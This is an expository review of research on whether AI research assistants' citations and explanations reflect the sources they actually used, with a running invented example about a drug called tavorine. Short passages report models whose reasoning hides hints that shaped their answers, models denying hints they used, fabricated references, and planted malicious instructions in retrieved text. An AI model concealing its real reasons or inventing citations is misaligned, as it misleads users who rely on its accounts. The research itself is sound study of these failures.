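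*Cited but Unused* (2026) tests this more directly by applying the replacement method to citations. A program finds a value that appears in both the answer and the retrieved passages, replaces it with a false one throughout the passages and their titles, and generates the answer again. If the model reports the new value, it used the passages, but if it reports the old one, it relied on memory and its original citation did not show where the value came from.

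The program discards cases where the model outputs both values or neither, and excludes questions that contain the value. The test needs only the text of the answers, so anyone could run it on an assistant whose documents they can edit. But the discarded cases may contain other errors, as with the memorisation ratio.

### Finding the sentences a model used

Researchers can test which sentences in a source affected a model's answer without relying on its citations. The simplest way is to delete each sentence in turn and see whether the answer changes, but a long document would require running the model hundreds of times.

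Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, reduced the number to 32. In each run, their program deletes about half the sentences at random and calculates the probability p that the model would still write the same statement. It then fits a simple formula to the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here vᵢ is 1 if sentence i is present and 0 if it is missing, and the weight wᵢ is that sentence's score. The fitting method pushes most weights to zero, which suits the problem because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

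Suppose an assistant has written that tavorine lowered pressure by 11 mmHg, a claim to which it assigns a probability of 0.60 given the whole abstract. Removing the pilot-study sentence lowers the probability to 0.02, while removing the main result instead raises it to 0.85. The formula therefore gives the pilot-study sentence a score of about +4.3 and the main result about −1.3. These scores identify the pilot-study sentence as the one the assistant misread, whereas a search for evidence supporting the claim would have found none.

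Cohen-Wang and colleagues tried ContextCite with two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, on questions and news summaries. Deleting the sentences that ContextCite ranked highest lowered the probability of the statement at least as much as deleting those chosen by other methods, such as similarity of meaning. When the text contained a planted malicious instruction, ContextCite ranked it first more than 95% of the time, which could be useful for assistants that read web pages.

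Llama-3-8B also judged its own answers more accurately when given only the top-ranked sentences instead of the whole text. It gave better answers when asked the original question again with only those sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that the model had sometimes found the right sentences but misread them among so much irrelevant material. This remedy would backfire in the tavorine example, where the main result has a negative score, because pruning could delete the only sentence with the right answer.

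Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, used deletion to choose better citations. For each statement in an answer, a model proposes up to ten sets of sentences to cite. A program then scores each set:

reward = log P(statement | only the cited sentences) − log P(statement | everything except the cited sentences)

If a citation is good, the model is still likely to write the statement when given only the cited sentence (the citation is sufficient), and less likely to write it when that sentence is removed from the source (the citation is necessary). Suppose the statement is that tavorine lowered pressure by 4 mmHg. If the model would write it with a probability of 0.50 given only the cited sentence, and 0.05 given everything else, the reward is log(0.50/0.05), or 2.3. If the citation were instead to the sentence about the 240 participants, the probabilities might be 0.03 and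 0.58, for a reward of −3.0.

The researchers started with an 8-billion-parameter model that already cited numbered sentences, as in *LongCite*. Its citation score, which combines precision and recall, was 73.8. Picking the highest-scoring set of citations raised it to 77.5, training the model to prefer such sets raised it to 77.9, and doing both raised it to 79.1. GPT-4o scored 65.6 when only prompted to cite. ContextCite, whose top sentences can also serve as citations, scored 64.3 with 32 runs and 68.9 with 256.

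A model could raise this reward by citing more text, since longer citations tend to be more sufficient. To prevent this, the researchers padded the shorter citations in the training pairs with random sentences. Without the padding, precision on one test was 63% instead of 82%, and the citations were nearly 50% longer.

The reward measures dependence, but in the evaluation GPT-4o judged only whether the cited sentences supported the statements. Correctness barely changed, from 69.6 before training to 69.8 after. An assistant that had misread the abstract would still report 11 mmHg, but it would probably cite the sentence about the pilot study, so an attentive reader could spot the mistake.

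*ProvenAI* (2026) separately scores whether the answer is right, whether the citations match the expected documents, and whether removing a document changes the answer or its citations.

### Where deletion misleads

The main result of a trial appears in the abstract, the results section and usually the discussion, and later reviews repeat it. Deleting one copy then leaves the model's answer unchanged, even though the model may have relied on that copy.

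Suppose two passages both give the 4 mmHg, and the model reports it with a probability of 0.80 if it has at least one of them and 0.10 if it has neither. Deleting only one doesn't change the probability, so neither passage appears to matter. Deleting passages at random works better because some runs remove both. ContextCite's formula would give each passage a weight of about 1.8, half of the combined effect. But its predictions would be somewhat off, because it assumes that effects add up, and here they don't. Cohen-Wang and colleagues identify this as a likely way for the method to fail and suggest checking its predictions against a few extra deletions.

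The same problem affects replacement. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) tested a model that reads many passages at once. When the researchers altered only some of the passages, the model favoured the original answer. When they altered all of them, the memorisation ratio was 2% to 15%. Only the second result is evidence of reliance on memory, because in the first case the model could still read the original answer in the unaltered passages.

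Deleting a sentence can also make the remaining ones unclear. Without the pilot-study sentence in the tavorine abstract, the "it" in the main result has nothing to refer to. A claim about the main trial would then become less likely, so the pilot study would seem to support that claim.

Tracing a statement is also difficult when it depends on the source only through an earlier statement. If an answer reads "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old," ContextCite can trace the year to the source but may find no source for the age, since the model derived it from its previous sentence. A summary that gives two blood pressure readings and then their difference would have the same problem.

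CoCo, ContextCite and SelfCite all need the probabilities of particular words, which many commercial models do not reveal. An alternative is to generate the answer many times with each version of the source and count how often the claim appears. A handful of runs per version is enough to tell a rate of 80% from 10%, but telling 80% from 78% would take about 6,500 runs per version. Counting can therefore find strong dependence on the source but can't rule out weak dependence.

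### Explanations that leave out the cause

Wallat and colleagues regard a citation as a kind of self-explanation, a model's account of its own answer. They adapted their test from one that Turpin and colleagues used in 2023 on chain-of-thought reasoning, the step-by-step working a model writes before it answers.

The test is to ask the assistant how much tavorine lowered blood pressure, then ask again with the remark "I think it was 11 mmHg." If the answer changes from 4 to 11, the remark caused the change, because nothing else was different. An honest explanation of the new answer would mention the remark. The model might instead write that the abstract reports a fall of 11 mmHg, which is accurate but conceals the real reason for the change.

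According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), Turpin and colleagues found that hints at a particular answer significantly shifted models' answers, but the models' reasoning did not mention the hints. Later research documented reasoning models that denied seeing a hint they had demonstrably used. Anthropic's 2025 study of such models, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, reached the conclusion stated in its title.

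*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful even when it doesn't mention a hint that influenced the answer. This is plausible, since an explanation can omit one influence and still describe steps that mattered. Testing whether the written steps mattered would require editing them and seeing whether the answer changes.

The omission is a serious problem for researchers, because someone who suspects that a drug works is likely to say so in the question, and the citation and the explanation may both fail to reveal that this affected the answer.

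### Asking about altered claims

A model that knows a fact should be much more confident in it than in similar falsehoods. Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Probing for Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, used this idea to detect hallucinations without any source. A model generates false variants of a claim by changing a name, a date, a number or a causal relation, and then gives its confidence in each version. If k is the number of variants:

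sensitivity = (1/k) × Σ |confidence in the claim − confidence in the variant|

Suppose the model has a confidence of 0.90 in "The trial lasted 12 weeks", 0.20 in "12 months" and 0.10 in "12 days". The sensitivity is 0.75, which suggests knowledge. If it gives 0.60 to "Patients took 10 mg a day", 0.55 to "5 mg" and 0.50 to "20 mg", the sensitivity is 0.075, and the dose is probably a guess.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
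|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence alone | 0.695 | 0.748 | 0.721 |
| Fact-checking with outside sources | 0.734 | 0.771 | 0.752 |
| Comparing several answers (SelfCheckGPT) | 0.759 | 0.789 | 0.774 |
| Comparing several answers (self-consistency) | 0.772 | 0.801 | 0.786 |
| Counterfactual probing | 0.833 | 0.800 | 0.816 |

F1 combines precision, the share of flagged claims that were hallucinations, with recall, the share of hallucinations that the method flagged. Probing raised fewer false alarms than self-consistency but found no more hallucinations. Its F1 was only 0.03 higher, and the test sets were small, with 100 questions from TruthfulQA, 200 factual statements and 50 known hallucinations.

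There are also reasons to doubt the method itself. The formula doesn't account for which version the model scores higher. If a model gives 0.20 to the claim and 0.90 to a variant, the sensitivity is 0.70, which the method treats as a sign of knowledge, even though the model evidently rates the claim as false. A false claim will also pass if the model is highly confident in it. In the paper's leading example, Feng writes that the method flagged "The Nile is the longest river at 7,000 km" because of minimal sensitivity, but the accompanying table lists its sensitivity as 0.72.

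Feng then had flagged claims rewritten with vaguer wording, such as "around" before a date. The average hallucination score fell from 0.73 to 0.49, but the method itself produced that score, so the drop does not show that the claims became more accurate. A scientific summary that replaces "4 mmHg" with "a few mmHg" avoids error mainly by giving the reader less information.

### Making models defend assigned answers

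A model that reviews its own answer often just repeats it. In *Counterfactual Debating with Preset Stances for Hallucination Elimination of LLMs*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) measured how often this explained GPT-3.5's mistakes. When the model reflected on its first answer, more than half of its final errors were wrong first answers it had kept. When the final answer was instead chosen by a vote among seven sampled answers, at least six of the seven gave the same wrong answer in about 40% of the errors.

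The method requires one copy of the model to explain why each possible answer is correct, even if it would have chosen a different one. A critic attacks each explanation, the first copy defends it, and a judge reads all the exchanges and picks an answer. In an ordinary debate, no copy has to defend an answer that none of them proposed.

The table shows GPT-3.5's scores. On HoVer and BoolQ, the model judges whether statements are true, and it is scored by F1, averaged over the true and false classes. CosmosQA and CommonsenseQA are multiple-choice tests, scored by accuracy.

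| Method | HoVer, 3 steps | HoVer, 4 steps | BoolQ | CosmosQA | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 61.1 | 58.9 | 77.7 | 78.3 | 74.7 |
| Self-reflection | 59.9 | 58.1 | 77.3 | 78.7 | 75.7 |
| Best earlier method | 64.8 | 61.8 | 82.7 | 81.3 | 77.3 |
| Preset stances with debate | 67.6 | 63.6 | 83.7 | 82.7 | 79.3 |

Preset stances beat the best earlier method on all five tests, by 1.0 to 2.8 points. Any one of these differences could be chance. On the multiple-choice tests, they amount to four and six questions out of 300. The fact that all five differences favor preset stances is stronger evidence than their size.

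The critics seem essential. When the judge saw only the one-sided explanations, accuracy fell to 76.3% on CosmosQA, below ordinary step-by-step reasoning, and to 75.0% on CommonsenseQA. GPT-3.5 could write a plausible case for any answer, so the explanations alone didn't help the judge much.

False positions were somewhat harder to defend under criticism. On HoVer, the copy arguing for the wrong answer gave in about 34% of the time after one round, even though its prompt told it to hold its position. The copy arguing for the right answer gave in about ten percentage points less often. This difference is a fairly weak signal of which answer is right, and a model that gives up the right answer in roughly a quarter of cases can't be relied on to defend it.

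Like Khan and colleagues' debates, this method needs the possible answers in advance. For numbers, a program could list every figure in the abstract that has the right unit. For tavorine, these are 4 and 11 mmHg. A different copy of the model would then have to argue for each figure, and the critic would be able to see the text. However, GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and Fang and colleagues did not test the method on summaries of documents.

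### Tests on scientific text

The experiments on sources and citations used encyclopedia articles, news and other general documents, and there may be no counterfactual test on scientific papers yet. Two papers from 2026 study scientific text, but they measure whether the source supports the claim, not what happens when either is changed.

*DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) compares each claim with all ten retrieved documents and with only the cited ones. If the first score is much higher, the assistant has found good evidence but attached the wrong reference. This is useful for diagnosing that error, but a post-rationalised citation would pass both comparisons. (The paper also uses "counterfactual" to describe questions that a judge model generates from an answer.) *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) concludes that no single reported number is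 trustworthy, because automatic checkers disagreed so much about whether passages supported claims. A test based on replaced values would avoid part of this problem, since a program only has to check which number the assistant returns.

Editing a scientific paper is harder than swapping one country for another. If someone changes the tavorine result from 4 to 9 mmHg in the abstract, the full paper will still contain the old confidence interval, p-value and table of blood pressure readings, and perhaps a discussion of why the effect was so small. A model that then reports 4 may have worked it out from the table, as a careful reader would. The editor must also change every figure that depends on the result, or instead choose a detail that stands alone, such as the daily dose.

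## Research assistants tested on scientific literature

OpenScholar, an open research assistant from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and the University of Washington, combines several remedies. It retrieves passages from papers, drafts an answer, criticises the draft and checks its own citations. In *OpenScholar*, Asai, He and colleagues (2024) tested the whole system on questions from scientists and then removed its parts one at a time, which gives a rough idea of what each part contributes. Its language models are out of date, but the report generator in Ai2's current assistant, Asta, developed out of this work, according to Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026). *Now in Nature* also announced that *Nature* had accepted the paper.

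### How OpenScholar writes an answer

OpenScholar goes through six steps:

1. It searches 45 million open-access papers, cut into blocks of 250 words, for the 100 passages closest in meaning to the question. It adds papers from Semantic Scholar and a web search.
2. A second model reads the question together with each passage and scores how relevant the passage is. Papers with more citations get a higher score, and no paper can supply more than three passages. For questions that need several papers, the ten best passages go to the language model.
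3. The language model drafts an answer with citations to the passages.
4. The same model writes up to three comments on the draft, for example that it covers only one kind of experiment. If something is missing, the model also writes a search query to find it.
5. The model revises the answer, one comment at a time, using any new passages.
6. The model looks for scientific claims without adequate support and adds citations to them.

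The last step adds citations but never removes a sentence. If the draft states without a citation that tavorine prevents strokes, for example, the model will cite a passage that seems to support the claim. If no passage does, the claim stays in the answer uncited. Even a well-chosen citation added this way is an afterthought of the kind that Wallat and colleagues describe, because the model attached it after writing the claim.

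Asai and colleagues also used this process to write training examples for a small model with 8 billion parameters. When a model compared the first drafts with the final versions, it rated the first draft higher about 20% of the time, because the revisions had changed too much or made the text repetitive.

### What each step adds

Experts supplied the 2,967 test questions. Most have no reference answer, so they can test only citations. For each of 100 computer science questions, experts also listed the points a good answer should contain, 4.4 on average. The table shows results for these 100 questions on a scale from 0 to 100. Citation F1 combines citation precision and recall.

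| System | Correctness | Citation F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 45.0 | 0.1 |
| GPT-4o with retrieved passages | 52.4 | 31.1 |
| GPT-4o in OpenScholar | 57.7 | 39.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B alone | 41.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with retrieved passages | 46.7 | 26.1 |
| OpenScholar's own 8B model | 51.1 | 47.9 |
| PaperQA2, a rival system | 45.6 | 48.0 |

Retrieval made the largest difference to citations. Without it, GPT-4o mostly cited papers that do not exist (79% of its references in computer science and 95% in biomedicine). OpenScholar's own model cited no such papers, as expected, since it cites only passages it has received. But its citation F1 was still below 50, so its references were real but far from adequate. The measure is somewhat harsh, because it judges each sentence separately and a citation in the next sentence often supplies the missing support.

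The other score, called "correctness", only partly measures whether an answer is correct. A language model assigns it, basing 40% on general qualities such as length, expertise and citations, and 60% on whether the answer contains the experts' points. An assistant can therefore raise its score by adding background and references, and a false statement about something the experts did not list might not lower the score.

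Asai and colleagues then removed one part at a time:

| Version | GPT-4o: correctness | GPT-4o: citation F1 | 8B model: correctness | 8B model: citation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 57.7 | 39.5 | 51.3 | 47.9 |
| Without relevance scoring | 52.4 | 22.9 | 49.6 | 28.2 |
| Without feedback | 55.1 | 31.0 | 51.1 | 50.2 |
| Without the citation check | 55.6 | 30.6 | 49.3 | 44.0 |

Scoring passages for relevance, to choose the right ones, mattered most. Without it, citation F1 fell by 17 points for GPT-4o and 20 for the small model. The citation check added 9 points for GPT-4o and 4 for the small model. Feedback added 8.5 points for GPT-4o, perhaps partly because this step can also fetch new papers. The small model cited slightly better without feedback, but with only 100 questions, that difference could easily be chance.

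Giving the model more passages did not reliably help. The ordinary Llama 3.1 8B gave better answers with ten passages than with five, but its answers got worse as the number grew further, and its citation F1 fell as low as 10. The version trained for OpenScholar could handle up to 20 passages.

### What experts prefer

Sixteen scientists compared the systems' answers to another 108 questions with experts' answers, which had taken an average of 56 minutes each to write. The figures are percentages.

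| System | System preferred | Tie | Expert preferred | Rated useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 31.9 | 13.8 | 54.2 | 69.7 |
| OpenScholar's own 8B model | 50.8 | 12.3 | 36.9 | 72.1 |
| GPT-4o in OpenScholar | 70.0 | 6.8 | 23.2 | 80.0 |

The scientists liked OpenScholar's answers, but their ratings are a poor measure of hallucination. They rated 70% of answers from GPT-4o alone as useful, although its citation F1 on the same questions was 0.7 out of 100. They spent about five minutes on each comparison, too little time to open many papers. In a sample of 59 written explanations for their choices, 29% mentioned how much an answer covered and only 9% mentioned its citations.

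Length does not seem to explain why scientists preferred OpenScholar's answers to the experts'. OpenScholar's answers with GPT-4o were 2.4 times as long, but when Asai and colleagues shortened 50 of OpenScholar's answers to a similar length, scientists still preferred the shortened answers or called a tie 75% of the time.

### PaperQA2 and the value of abstaining

PaperQA2, from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, is an agent, meaning that the language model decides which step to take next. It can therefore search again if its first keywords find too little. *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, 2024) tested it on 248 multiple-choice questions about biology. Each answer appears in the body of a paper but not in its abstract, and ideally nowhere else in the literature. One option is that there is too little information to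 answer.

Nine people who had or were working towards a doctorate in biology or a related science answered subsets of the same questions. They had about a week and could use any online tool. The table shows approximate results per 100 questions. The wrong answers, the human abstentions and the scores in the last two columns are calculated from the published averages.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
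|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaperQA2 | 66 | 12 | 22 | 54 | 30 |
| Human experts | 68 | 24 | 8 | 44 | −4 |

PaperQA2 and the experts got about the same number right, but PaperQA2 gave half as many wrong answers because it abstained more. For this test, "superhuman" in the paper's title refers to PaperQA2's precision, the share of attempted answers that were right (85% against the experts' 74%). The comparison may be unfair to the experts, who received $3 to $12 per question as a reward for answering as many correctly as possible. If there was no penalty for wrong answers, guessing was the sensible strategy, for the reason Kalai and colleagues give for language models.

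Before PaperQA2 answers, a language model summarises each promising passage as it relates to the question and scores its relevance. Accuracy fell significantly when the researchers removed this step. But when a weaker model such as GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the summaries, accuracy was lower than with no summaries. The step can also introduce errors. If the summary of the tavorine passage gives the pilot study's 11 mmHg as the main result, the model that writes the final answer receives only the wrong figure.

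Longer texts are a harder test. Skarlinski and colleagues used PaperQA2 to write 240 encyclopedia articles about human genes and called this version WikiCrow. Experts compared statements from these articles with statements from Wikipedia's articles on the same genes, without knowing the source of each statement.

| | WikiCrow | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Cited and supported | 83.0% | 61.5% |
| Cited but not supported | 13.5% | 24.9% |
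| No citation | 3.5% | 13.6% |

WikiCrow did clearly better, but the experts judged how well each statement was sourced, and an uncited sentence in Wikipedia may still be true. Wikipedia is also a lower standard than a specialist's review article. Of WikiCrow's 23 unsupported statements, the researchers attributed 10 to a missing or overly broad reference and 12 to faulty reasoning, such as going further than the source did. The reasoning errors, which a better reference would not have fixed, affected about 7% of WikiCrow's statements.

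Skarlinski and colleagues also had PaperQA2 look for papers that contradict a given claim. In a test with equal numbers of true and false claims, it wrongly flagged 7% of the true ones. It then flagged 6.85% of 3,180 claims from 93 biology papers. At the same false-alarm rate, nearly all of these flags could be false alarms. However, experts who read the system's reasoning agreed with 70 of 100 flags, which suggests that the false-alarm rate was lower on real papers.

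However, agreement was weaker when experts judged claims from the same passages without seeing that reasoning. They agreed with the system on 60% of claims and with each other on 76%. The 70% and 60% figures are not directly comparable because the two experiments used different mixes of claims. The second experiment is the better test, though, because the system's answers could not influence the experts.

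### Audits of products in use

In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) audited public products from outside, so the developers did not choose the test conditions. The products included versions of ChatGPT, Perplexity, Copilot, Gemini and You.com. Several ran in "deep research" mode, in which the product searches in several rounds and writes a long report.

The audit splits an answer into statements and fills in two tables, each with a row for every statement and a column for every source. The first records which sources each statement cites, and the second records which sources actually support it. Suppose an answer about tavorine lists a trial and a review and makes three statements:

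| Statement | Cites | Supported by |
|---|---|---|
| Tavorine lowers blood pressure in type 2 diabetes | The trial | The trial |
| The effect lasts for years | The trial | Neither |
| Side effects were mild | Nothing | The review |

One of the two citations is right, so citation accuracy is 50%. One of the three statements has no support in any listed source, so 33% are unsupported. The third statement counts as supported even though a reader would have to work out where the support is.

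Across the products, citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80%. In deep research mode, 74.6% of You.com's statements and 97.5% of Perplexity's had no support in their own sources.

The figure for Perplexity is hard to reconcile with that range. A citation can be correct only if its statement is supported, so at least 40% of Perplexity's citations would have to belong to the 2.5% of its statements that had support. This is possible only if most of its other statements had few citations or none. The audit's program also left out about 15% of the web pages because it could not open them, and some of those were behind paywalls. A statement supported only by a paywalled journal would then presumably count as unsupported, which could make assistants that cite scientific papers look worse than they are.

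GPT-5 judged whether the sources supported the statements, although it also powered one of the audited products. On 100 cases labelled by people, its verdicts correlated only moderately with theirs (0.62). The audit is therefore good evidence that many citations in these products failed in 2025, but weak evidence about how the products compare. Fan and colleagues' later test of newer models with web search suggests the same.

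Narayanan Venkit and colleagues also measured whether answers to debated questions included any opposing statements. GPT-5's deep research mode included none in 54.7% of its answers, and Copilot's included none in 94.8%. The test was lenient, since a single opposing statement was enough for an answer to count as balanced. However, a one-sided answer can be right when all the evidence points one way.

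*When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on AI health misinformation, reports that the SourceCheckup project found valid links did not guarantee fully supported medical answers, even from models that retrieve documents. The paper adds that a real source that supports a claim can still be unsuitable for the reader's purpose because of its age, study design or study population.

### Conclusions broader than the study

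A summary can cite the right paper, repeat its numbers correctly and still claim too much. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for three ways in which a summary can broaden a conclusion:

| Change | Original | Summary |
|---|---|---|
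| Drops the quantity | Blood pressure fell in 60% of patients on tavorine | Patients on tavorine have lower blood pressure |
| Moves from past to present tense | Tavorine lowered blood pressure | Tavorine lowers blood pressure |
| Turns a finding into advice | Patients on tavorine had lower blood pressure | Doctors should prescribe tavorine |

(The examples are invented.) Some of these changes are harmless. Scientists often state well-established results in the present tense, and 54% of the original abstracts already contained at least one such broad conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee therefore tested only whether a conclusion was broader than the original, not whether it was justified.

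Telling the model to avoid inaccuracies, the most natural remedy, made things worse. The table compares this prompt with a simple request for a summary and an instruction to work step by step. For each prompt, it shows how many more summaries than originals contained a broad conclusion, as a percentage of the texts.

| Model and texts | Simple | Step by step | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, 200 abstracts | 7% | 5% | 15.5% |
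| GPT-4 Turbo, 200 abstracts | 16.5% | 12.5% | 21.5% |
| ChatGPT-4o, 100 medical abstracts | 45% | 55% | 60% |

(The 16.5% is calculated from the paper's count of 33 out of 200.) Overall, the request for accuracy nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion, and it is unclear why. The prompt named no particular error, so a model could get the names and numbers right and still draw a broad conclusion. An instruction to keep the original's tense and population might work better.

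Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralised in about 70% of cases, while summaries by three versions of Claude were not significantly broader than the originals. Several newer models did worse than older ones. The odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0, where the model always picks the most likely token, than at 0.7. However, people who use a chatbot through its website usually cannot change the temperature.

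Human summarisers did much better than the models. NEJM Journal Watch publishes expert summaries of medical articles, and these did not contain significantly more broad conclusions than the articles themselves. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries of the same articles as in the experts'. The paper describes this as "nearly five times more likely", which overstates the difference a little, because odds ratios exaggerate differences in probability when events are common. For example, with the simple prompt, ChatGPT-4o gave broad conclusions in 65 of its summaries of 100 medical abstracts, compared with 20 of the abstracts themselves. That is about three times as many, but the odds are over seven times as high.

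All ten models are out of date, but Zhang and colleagues still found a related fault in 2026. Models sometimes stated a recommendation more strongly than the guideline they were quoting. An exact quote helps only readers who notice small differences in wording, such as "lowered" versus "lowers".

### Accurate reports of bad sources

An assistant can also err by accurately reporting a source it should have ignored. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) gave models documents about invented government agencies, crimes and disasters. The documents imitated sources ranging from an encyclopedia to a fan fiction site, and each came with a web address. In one pair, the encyclopedia put an agency's annual budget at $11 billion, and a short story put it at $9.5 billion.

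When a reliable and an unreliable document disagreed, models usually chose the reliable one, especially if they could reason before answering. They did much worse when the only relevant document was unreliable. Despite instructions to ignore sources that were not clearly trustworthy and to abstain if unsure, every model repeated the unreliable information more than 35% of the time, and most did so nearly always. Yet the same models could correctly identify the better sources when asked directly.

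Ahdritz and Kleiman conclude that the models recognise differences in quality but struggle to avoid copying the text they are given. An answer copied this way would score perfectly on standard measures of faithfulness.

The models tested are from 2025 or earlier. A research assistant that searches only scientific papers will not find fan fiction, but its problem is probably harder, because a badly run trial looks much like a good one. The researchers also tested the models on 413 pairs of real news articles, each pairing one from a reliable outlet with one from an unreliable outlet. The models generally made more errors on these than on the artificial documents, perhaps because the articles in each pair were written in similar styles.

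OpenScholar and PaperQA2 use citation counts as a sign of quality. This may filter out some poor papers, but it also puts new ones at a disadvantage. If a large recent trial finds that a drug has no effect, it will have fewer citations than the small trial it contradicts.

### Numbers for systematic reviews

Systematic reviews collect every study on a question and often average their results, so one wrong number can change the conclusion. Suppose three trials of equal size found that tavorine lowered systolic pressure by 4, 3 and 0 mmHg more than placebo, an average of 2.3 mmHg. If an assistant enters the pilot study's 11 instead of the 4, the average doubles to 4.7. The 11 shouldn't be averaged with the others at all, because it measures a fall over time rather than a difference from placebo, but readers couldn't tell that from the table.

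People make many such mistakes too. *SciDaSynth* describes a tool in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 extract data from papers into a table for a researcher to check and correct. In a user study, people using the tool were faster than the human baseline and about as accurate. But accuracy was below 90% in both conditions, even though the questions were simple. Even at 90% per entry, a row of five entries for one trial would be entirely correct only 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

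An assistant that matches a single person is therefore not accurate enough for a review. Reviewers commonly deal with human error by having two people extract the same data separately and compare their tables. If each gets 10% of the entries wrong, independently of the other, both will be wrong on only 1%, and most of the other errors will show up as disagreements. A model could replace one person, but the other would have to extract the data before seeing the model's answers, or the two tables would not be independent. The model's errors would also have to differ from the person's, and a misleading sentence like the one about the pilot study may cause errors in both tables.

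Having a person check the model's table instead is quicker but catches fewer errors. If people caught errors at the same rates as in Irons and colleagues' experiment, a table with 10% of its entries wrong would still have about 2% wrong after they checked it against passages from the article, and 6% after they checked it against a model's explanations.

Skarlinski and colleagues found that better document-reading software made no significant difference to PaperQA2's multiple-choice results, but they had the impression that it was crucial for extracting data from tables. Scores on questions about text may therefore be a poor guide to how well an assistant extracts numbers.

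### How researchers check answers

Users of many assistants have to find the remaining errors themselves. For *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) watched 16 academics, 11 of them doctoral students, use tools such as ChatGPT, Perplexity and Gemini for research tasks they had already planned. The participants thought aloud for half an hour and then answered questions. They learned only afterwards that the study was about checking.

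Participants mostly checked an answer when it clashed with something they already knew. Those summarising a paper they had read before noticed wrong details, while those summarising an unfamiliar paper often accepted the summary. Errors are therefore most likely to go unnoticed in unfamiliar papers, where the assistant is supposed to be most useful. Six participants put off checking until they needed the information for their own writing. Six also noticed inaccuracies and let them pass, in one case because the difference between two versions of a model did not matter for the task.

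A successful check could make people less careful. One participant, who had received inaccurate quotes in the past, looked up a quote, found it in the paper and did not check the next two. A single check is weak evidence. If 14% of an assistant's citations fail to support its statements, as in WikiCrow's articles, a reader has an 86% chance of finding nothing wrong after one check and a 64% chance after three. A reader would need to check about 20 citations to have a 95% chance of finding at least one bad one.

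The checks often failed. One participant searched a paper for "mind perception theory" and found nothing because the paper only used the phrase "mind perception". Others could not find a passage because the tool had reworded it. One participant asked three times for sources on a new research area and received invented references. Another rejected a paper because a search tool had wrongly labelled it a systematic review, an error that would appear in the finished work only as a missing source.

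Many answers also looked more relevant than they were. They began by repeating the user's question and listed papers with suitable titles, but some of those papers were about something else. Some participants then reread their prompts, assuming they had made the mistake.

With 16 participants, the study can show what kinds of problems occur but not how often. It may also make researchers look more careful than they are, because people may check more when they know they are being watched, and thinking aloud does not reveal unconscious decisions not to check. Physicians described similar habits in *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, an interview study in the United States and the Netherlands. They checked answers against their own knowledge and gut feeling, and some found it reassuring that a tool listed its sources.

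Elicit now highlights the passages in a paper that its content comes from, which should spare users from searching for the source of a reworded sentence. Its help page also lists internal evaluations of how common hallucinations are and double-checking with custom models, but gives no error rate. Users need an error rate for each task to decide how much to check, because an assistant that rarely misstates a trial's size may often misstate its result.

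Visani Scozzi and colleagues recommend that tools encourage checking, particularly by people who are new to a subject. They also recommend that tools describe each paper by what it contains instead of by what the user asked for, and mark which parts of an answer come from retrieved documents and which from the model's training. Marking the sources this way would be useful, but a tool would need counterfactual checks to do it reliably.
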